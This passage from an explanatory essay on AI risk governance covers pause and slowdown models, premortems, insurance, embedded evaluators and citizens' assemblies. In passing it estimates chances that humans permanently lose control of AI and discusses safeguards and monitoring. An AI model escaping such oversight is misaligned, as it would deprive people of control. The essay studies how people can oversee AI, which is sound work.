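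The answer depends on how much protection safety research produces, which nobody knows. Gan takes most of his other numbers from the AI Futures Project's judgements. At full speed, AI would go from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly everything in 18 months, with a 75% chance that humans permanently lose control. Without protection, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research has to halve the danger almost six times. If each halving takes about three months with all of a company's computing power, the research takes about 17 of the regulator's 30 months (18 plus the 12 months of delay). If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, no policy can satisfy both promises.

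Gan's main policy, "learn-then-replay", puts all computing power into safety research first and develops more capable systems afterwards. Computing power doubles every six months in his model, so a company that starts a year late can follow its original schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. The safety research productivity this policy requires is at most 21% above the minimum that any policy requires. At that productivity, it reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, but customers lose all the value of AI services over the first two years and 13% over five years. If research is as productive as Gan's main estimate, the version with the smallest loss to customers spends 7.5 months on safety first, and they lose 4.1% over five years.

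These figures illustrate how the parts of the problem fit together and are not forecasts. The 75% is far above the 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 that specialists gave in the 2022 tournament, although losing control need not mean extinction. Nobody can yet measure a monthly risk of catastrophe, so the ceiling would depend on the assessors' judgement. A limit of 1% a month is also lenient, since 30 months at that rate would add up to a 26% chance of catastrophe.

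### Slowing down, and what it could cost

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower AI development in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to Gan, he argued that slowing down could gain a year or two to test AI systems, understand how they work and make them follow human intentions. The news agency ANI reported that Amodei wanted companies to coordinate their pace and governments to cooperate, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with him. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the whole industry did not need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat.

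Earlier that year, Häggström had criticised Amodei for insisting that pushing AI forward was the only option, and feared that ambition would lead Amodei to launch a superintelligence without asking anyone else. The September essay clearly changes emphasis, but it also fits the race models. A company that slows down alone may lose the prize to a rival, but it keeps its place if its rivals slow down too. An agreed slowdown could also protect today's leading companies from newcomers, so their support for one doesn't prove they put the public's interest first.

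The case against slowing down rests on both the benefits people would lose and the harm a pause could cause. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. Development could move to less careful companies or countries, or into secret military programmes. A pause that comes too early could look pointless, so that people refuse another when they need it. Enforcing a worldwide pause might require dangerous powers of surveillance, and a temporary measure could become permanent. He doesn't say how likely any of these outcomes is, and some are unlikely to happen together, since a pause that countries easily evade is unlikely to become a permanent worldwide ban.

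A pause could also leave existing dangers in place. Gan distinguishes the risk of using a powerful system, which grows each month, from the risk of building a stronger one, which depends on the size of the increase in capability. Slower development spreads the same increases over more months, so it raises the first risk and does not reduce the second unless researchers use the time to make systems safer. The AI Futures Project's options include a pause during which companies use all their computing power to serve customers. This would temporarily stop them from building stronger systems but would not make systems safer.

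Computing power would also keep growing during a pause. Bostrom fears that companies would leap ahead when the pause ended, and that this would be more dangerous than steady progress. In Gan's model, the same growth makes a late start safer, because the company returns to its original pace and uses the extra power for safety. Which outcome follows depends on whether anything limits speed after the pause. A regulator who wants the safer outcome has to set that limit before the pause begins, while companies still have something to gain by agreeing to it.

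## What helps decision-makers see and weigh a disaster that has not happened?

Independent inspection has the best evidence behind it, and imagination exercises have little. The remedies also address different failures. A premortem may help people think of a disaster, and wider ranges may help them estimate it, but neither gives a company a reason to care about harm to other people. Insurers and outside evaluators can give it one, depending on who pays them and what they are free to say.

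### Imagining that the plan has failed

In a premortem, a team pretends that its plan has already failed and works out why. The psychologist Gary Klein described the method in the Harvard Business Review in 2007. The leader announces that the project has failed badly, each member spends a few minutes alone writing down reasons, and they take turns reading them out. In one session Klein recounts, an executive suggested that a billion-dollar environmental project had failed because interest waned when the chief executive retired.

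Klein supported the method with research on prospective hindsight, which means explaining a future event as if it had already happened. In a 1989 study, Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington asked people to explain events described as past or future, and as certain or uncertain, and then looked at the number and kind of reasons they gave. They did not check whether the reasons were correct, although Klein wrote that the study had found that prospective hindsight makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes. People gave more reasons when the event was certain, but setting it in the past made little difference by itself, so a leader could probably say "this plan will fail" to the same effect as "this plan has failed."

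Pretending to look back on a failure may also be less informative than looking back on a real one. *Prototypical prospection* proposes that people imagine future events in a more stereotyped way than past ones, partly because what actually happened shapes their picture of the past. An invented failure has no facts to do this, so a premortem may only add detail to the disaster everyone already expects. More detail would not have helped the Gore commission, which was already thinking about bombs in luggage.

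Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins (2010) tested premortems by asking 178 people to judge a university's plan for a flu epidemic. A premortem lowered confidence in the plan more than listing pros and cons did. Lower confidence is useful if people were overconfident, but nobody carried out the plan, so the experiment can't show that their judgments became more accurate.

Premortems may help more by making it easier to voice concerns than by identifying more dangers. The evening before Challenger's launch, a manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody answered. In a premortem everyone has to name a weakness, so doing so doesn't look disloyal. But Thiokol's engineers had already described the failure by then, and a longer list of dangers would not have changed who made the decision.

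### A premortem of an AI attack

In 2026, researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center published a premortem of a large terrorist attack carried out with the help of AI. They picked one dramatic scenario, examined current threats and weaknesses, and worked through how such an attack would probably come about. Stephen Casper, one of the researchers, told the Harvard Gazette that they hoped to help prevent such an attack, or at least to prepare a better-informed discussion afterwards so that it would not happen again. The Delphi study set its threshold at a million deaths, but the premortem counted any attack that caused more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, because some AI laws use similar thresholds.

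Casper expects the danger to come mainly from poorly protected models and from open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. For models that stay under a developer's control, he recommends several layers of protection: limiting what the model can do in dangerous fields, training it to refuse harmful requests, and monitoring its activity and its users. He accepts that a model that can't help a terrorist with biology will also be less useful to honest biologists. Open-weight models have fewer reliable safeguards.

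A premortem assumes that the disaster happens, so it can't show how likely the disaster is. Casper bases his belief that "something's eventually going to happen" instead on how reliably dangerous AI abilities have spread in the past. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, predicts that AI will change terrorism gradually, and repeats a warning that many claims rest on speculative worst cases. The two views are fairly close, because gradual improvement could still lead to an attack that kills more than 50 people. Casper's safeguards would be worth having on either view, since they also prevent smaller crimes.

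### Rehearsing a disaster

In a scenario exercise, officials act out or plan their response to an imagined event. Working with scenarios can change experts' stated preferences. Shardul Phadnis and colleagues (2015) asked transport experts to judge long-term investments against several imagined futures. The experts shifted towards more flexible options but became no less confident in their judgements.

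Evidence on whether exercises change later decisions comes mostly from individual cases, and two of them are discouraging. In July 2004, about 300 officials rehearsed their response to an imaginary hurricane that flooded New Orleans and killed more than 60,000 people. The organisers put off some of the follow-up work for lack of money, and the plan was still unfinished when Hurricane Katrina flooded the city thirteen months later. In October 2016, the British government rehearsed its response to a flu pandemic in Exercise Cygnus and concluded that the country was not ready for a severe one. It had not carried out many of the exercise's recommendations when COVID-19 arrived. The exercise began when the imaginary disease was already widespread, so officials practised coping with a pandemic more than stopping one.

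Neither case has a comparison group, so we can't rule out that the exercises saved some lives. But both times, officials pictured the disaster in detail and still gave it too little weight, putting other work first.

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) suggests a way to make exercises more useful. It assembles a library of AI crises and identifies which government abilities each would require. If the same preparations are best across the library, a government could start on them before anyone agrees how likely the crises are. This result is tentative and depends on which scenarios the library contains. The scenarios also differed about as much within one type of threat as between types, so rehearsing one AI cyberattack would be poor preparation for others.

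### Longer lists and wider ranges

*Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*, a 2025 review by Davies and Roy-Stang, matches common biases with possible remedies. Because people tend to act on the first ideas that come to mind, it recommends that companies require teams of AI developers to document several risks before choosing which to work on. Most of the evidence comes from other fields, and it proposes experiments to test whether the biases affect decisions about AI as expected.

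Asking one person for a long list of dangers can backfire if they struggle to fill it, as people did when asked for ten alternative outcomes in Schwarz's experiment. A manager can avoid this by asking five people for two dangers each.

The review also recommends graphs, and tools for sampling from a probability distribution, to help people account for how often something usually happens. Sampling could give officials some experience of a danger they have never met, but only if they draw enough samples. If the risk of disaster is 1 in 1,000, an official needs about 3,000 draws for a 95% chance of seeing one. Officials also won't see any disaster that the tool's designers left out.

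Stating a range makes uncertainty visible, but people usually make their ranges too narrow. In a study by Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa published in 1982, people gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the right answer. About 40% of the answers fell outside the ranges, when only 2% should have. After people received feedback and were urged to widen their ranges, more than 20% of the answers still fell outside.

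Independent reviewers can catch errors like these. METR (2026) examined the section of Anthropic's February risk report on AI speeding up AI research, and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its small sample, its wording and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. METR's review helps decision-makers judge how much to rely on the survey, but it doesn't show that the risk was higher than Anthropic thought.

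### Training that fades

Teaching people about biases has a mixed record. Geoffrey Fong and Richard Nisbett (1991) taught students a statistical rule with examples from either sport or ability testing. Immediately afterwards, they used the rule equally well in both fields. Two weeks later, they had lost part of the benefit in the field they hadn't studied. This suggests that training may help less with unprecedented disasters, which nobody can practise on.

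Some training does have lasting effects. Anne-Laure Sellier and colleagues (2019) had 290 graduate students play a game designed to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports existing beliefs. Some played before solving a business case modelled on the Challenger launch, and others played after. Nobody told them the case was a test. Those who had already played were 29% less likely to choose the worse option. Welton Chang and colleagues (2016) found that less than an hour of training made forecasters 6% to 11% more accurate over tournaments that lasted most of a year. But those forecasters could practise on many questions and find out the answers.

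When Hans Korteling and colleagues (2021) looked for studies of whether such training lasts or carries over to new situations, they found only a dozen. They judged this too little evidence to conclude that the training substantially improves real-life decisions. Requiring every risk report to include a list of alternatives, a range and an outside review is probably safer, because it doesn't depend on people remembering their training.

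### Compulsory insurance

If a company could not pay for all the harm it might cause, the law can require it to buy insurance, so that it pays for part of the risk in advance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when this makes companies more careful. Trout works for a company that insures AI, but that company did not fund the research.

Insurance can also make companies less careful, because the insurer pays for their accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers can counteract it by charging risky customers more, inspecting them, refusing to cover them or leaving them to pay part of each loss. Insurance reduces harm overall only if these measures outweigh the moral hazard.

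The firm worth $50 billion would not spend $2 billion to remove a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in harm, because doing so would save it only $0.5 billion. Suppose the law required the firm to carry $200 billion of insurance, and the insurer charged the expected cost of its payments, 0.01 × $200 billion, or $2 billion. If the insurer dropped this charge once the firm removed the risk, the firm would save $2.5 billion in all, so it would buy the safety measure.

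If the insurer can't tell safe firms from dangerous ones, it will charge both the same. Removing the risk then saves the firm $0.5 billion, as before. For a smaller disaster costing $100 billion, the firm has less incentive to be careful than it would without insurance, because the policy covers the whole cost and the firm saves nothing by preventing it.

An insurer that is too small to pay in full does little better. If it has $20 billion, it can lose no more than that, so a premium of $0.2 billion covers its expected payments. The firm then saves only $0.7 billion by removing the risk, so it again does nothing. Insurance can't correct the incentives for human extinction at all, because no insurer would have to pay for it.

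Trout finds that insurance is most promising for catastrophes that harm people other than a company's customers, because customers already punish a company for faulty products. He doubts that the market will produce the right kind of policy on its own, since competing insurers may underprice a risk to win business. He recommends compulsory insurance that covers only catastrophes, provided by a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its customers. The law would also bar developers from insuring themselves through companies they own. Members of a mutual share its losses, so each has a reason to want the others to be careful, though they might also agree to keep standards low.

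Pricing such policies would be hard. Critics cited in AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* point to cyber insurance, which is still immature after two decades. The essay proposes that the American government run an exercise to collect estimates of the damage from AI catastrophes. One model is a government terrorism insurance programme, which in 2024 asked insurers what they would lose if a bomb contaminated part of Atlanta. The insurers' answers can be used to estimate how large the losses might be, but not how likely the attack is.

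Little direct evidence exists on how well any of these legal remedies would work for AI. Because of this uncertainty, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) consulted 24 American experts for *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Insurers and regulators can only judge risks they have information about. Outsiders used to test AI models mostly just before release, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. The Hugging Face attack happened during development, so a test of the finished model could not have caught it. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do the earlier testing itself, but it is right about the timing.

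Anthropic began to give outsiders earlier access in October 2026. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR would get access similar to an employee's. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says that six researchers received company laptops and office space. Anthropic gave up the right to block what they publish. It can ask them to remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data, but METR can tell readers what kind of information it removed and whether it agreed with the removal. Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators' practice of stationing inspectors in large banks.

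Research on banks gives the comparison some support. In 1983, an American office that supervised savings banks in Texas and nearby states moved to another city and lost many of its staff. John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche (2021) found that savings banks there then took more risks than similar ones elsewhere. However, the office's inspectors worked for the government and could do more than publish a report.

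Who pays the auditors also matters. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported it as just under the legal limit. In a two-year experiment, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a common fund and had others check their work. These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that broke the limit, and the factories polluted less. This is unusually strong evidence, although pollution is much easier to measure than the risk of an AI catastrophe.

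METR is fairly independent by this standard. Its *Featured Research* page says that it accepts no payment for assessing risks, although companies give it free access to their models. Accenture, the consulting firm that Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, is less independent. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other large business with the companies they assess.

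All of this is voluntary, so a company can offer less than it promised. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of Sam Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic on employee-level access. Even a very well-informed evaluator can only warn people, as Challenger's engineers did, though METR can warn the public.

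### Giving risk-bearers a say

Companies can ask the public directly, but they don't have to act on the answers. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) reports that Microsoft AI published a draft code of conduct for its models on September 14 and allowed six weeks for public comment. People who comment on such drafts are rarely representative of everyone the technology could harm.

A citizens' assembly avoids that problem by choosing members at random, usually so that they match the population in age, sex and region. Over several weekends, the members hear from experts and campaigners, discuss the question and vote on recommendations. This gives them much more time to think than a poll does.

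Whether a citizens' assembly leads to change depends on the government. In 2017, an Irish assembly of 99 citizens recommended changing the constitution's near-total ban on abortion. The government put the main question to a binding referendum the next year, and 66% of voters agreed. In France, 150 citizens produced 149 proposals on climate change, but they had only President Emmanuel Macron's promise to pass the proposals on unfiltered. The government weakened or dropped many of them, and in 2021 the members rated its response 3.3 out of 10.

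Assemblies can also ask some members to speak for future people. In 2015 the Japanese town of Yahaba asked some residents to speak as if they lived there in 2060. They gave more weight to long-term problems than residents who spoke for themselves. This was role-play in one small town, but it is one of the few remedies that both help people imagine the future and represent the interests of those who will live in it.

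A citizens' assembly can say how much risk its members would accept for a given benefit, which expertise can't settle, but it can't say how likely an AI catastrophe is. When the danger is worldwide, an assembly in one country, like that country's government, leaves out most of the people at risk because they live elsewhere.

### When precaution creates another danger

Hans Jonas argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) that when a technology could destroy humanity, decision-makers should give bad forecasts priority over good ones. He thought nobody has the right to gamble with everyone else's existence, however large the possible benefit. The rule is meant to offset people's tendency to neglect dangers they cannot picture.

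The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strict precaution forbids every option, because precautions carry risks too. He thought it seems to give clear advice only because people notice some dangers, often the ones that come to mind most easily, and overlook the rest. Wiener likewise warned that precaution can create a new catastrophic risk.

The 2003 Iraq war shows how much harm can come from acting on a mistaken belief about a threat. Homeland Security News Wire's *History of Hype and the Possibility of a Dystopian Future* says that the United States invaded because it wrongly believed that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction and might give them to al-Qaeda. The war and the civil war that followed killed about 200,000 Iraqi civilians and 4,418 American service members. The journalist Ron Suskind reported that, before the invasion, Vice President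 Dick Cheney wanted officials to respond to a 1% chance of al-Qaeda getting a nuclear weapon as if it were a certainty.

Suppose the invasion removed a 1% chance of a terrorist attack with such weapons. Counting only deaths, it was worthwhile if

0.01 × deaths in the attack > 204,000

so the attack would have had to kill more than 20 million people. Officials in 2003 did not know how many people the war would kill. But even if they had expected a tenth as many deaths, the attack would have had to kill 2 million. An official who treated the 1% as a certainty would have set that figure at about 20,000, a hundred times too low. (The war had other aims as well, and its supporters would have put the chance above 1%.)

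Jonas could reply that his rule covers only threats to humanity's existence, and that a bad prognosis for the war also deserved priority. Both replies are fair, but under the second, the rule can't guide a choice when every option has a terrible worst case. Sunstein accepts special precautions against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, provided officials also count what the precautions cost. Jonas and Sunstein disagree least about cheap measures that create no comparable danger, such as watertight doors at Fukushima.

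Restrictions on open-weight AI models are a harder case. Casper's warning about these models is a reason to restrict them, but *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that closing access, on its own, moves the danger to places that are harder to see and govern. It recommends combining safety tests before release, checks built into computer chips, and oversight by institutions. A regulator considering a ban would therefore have to estimate how many dangerous users it would stop and how many it would only make harder to detect.
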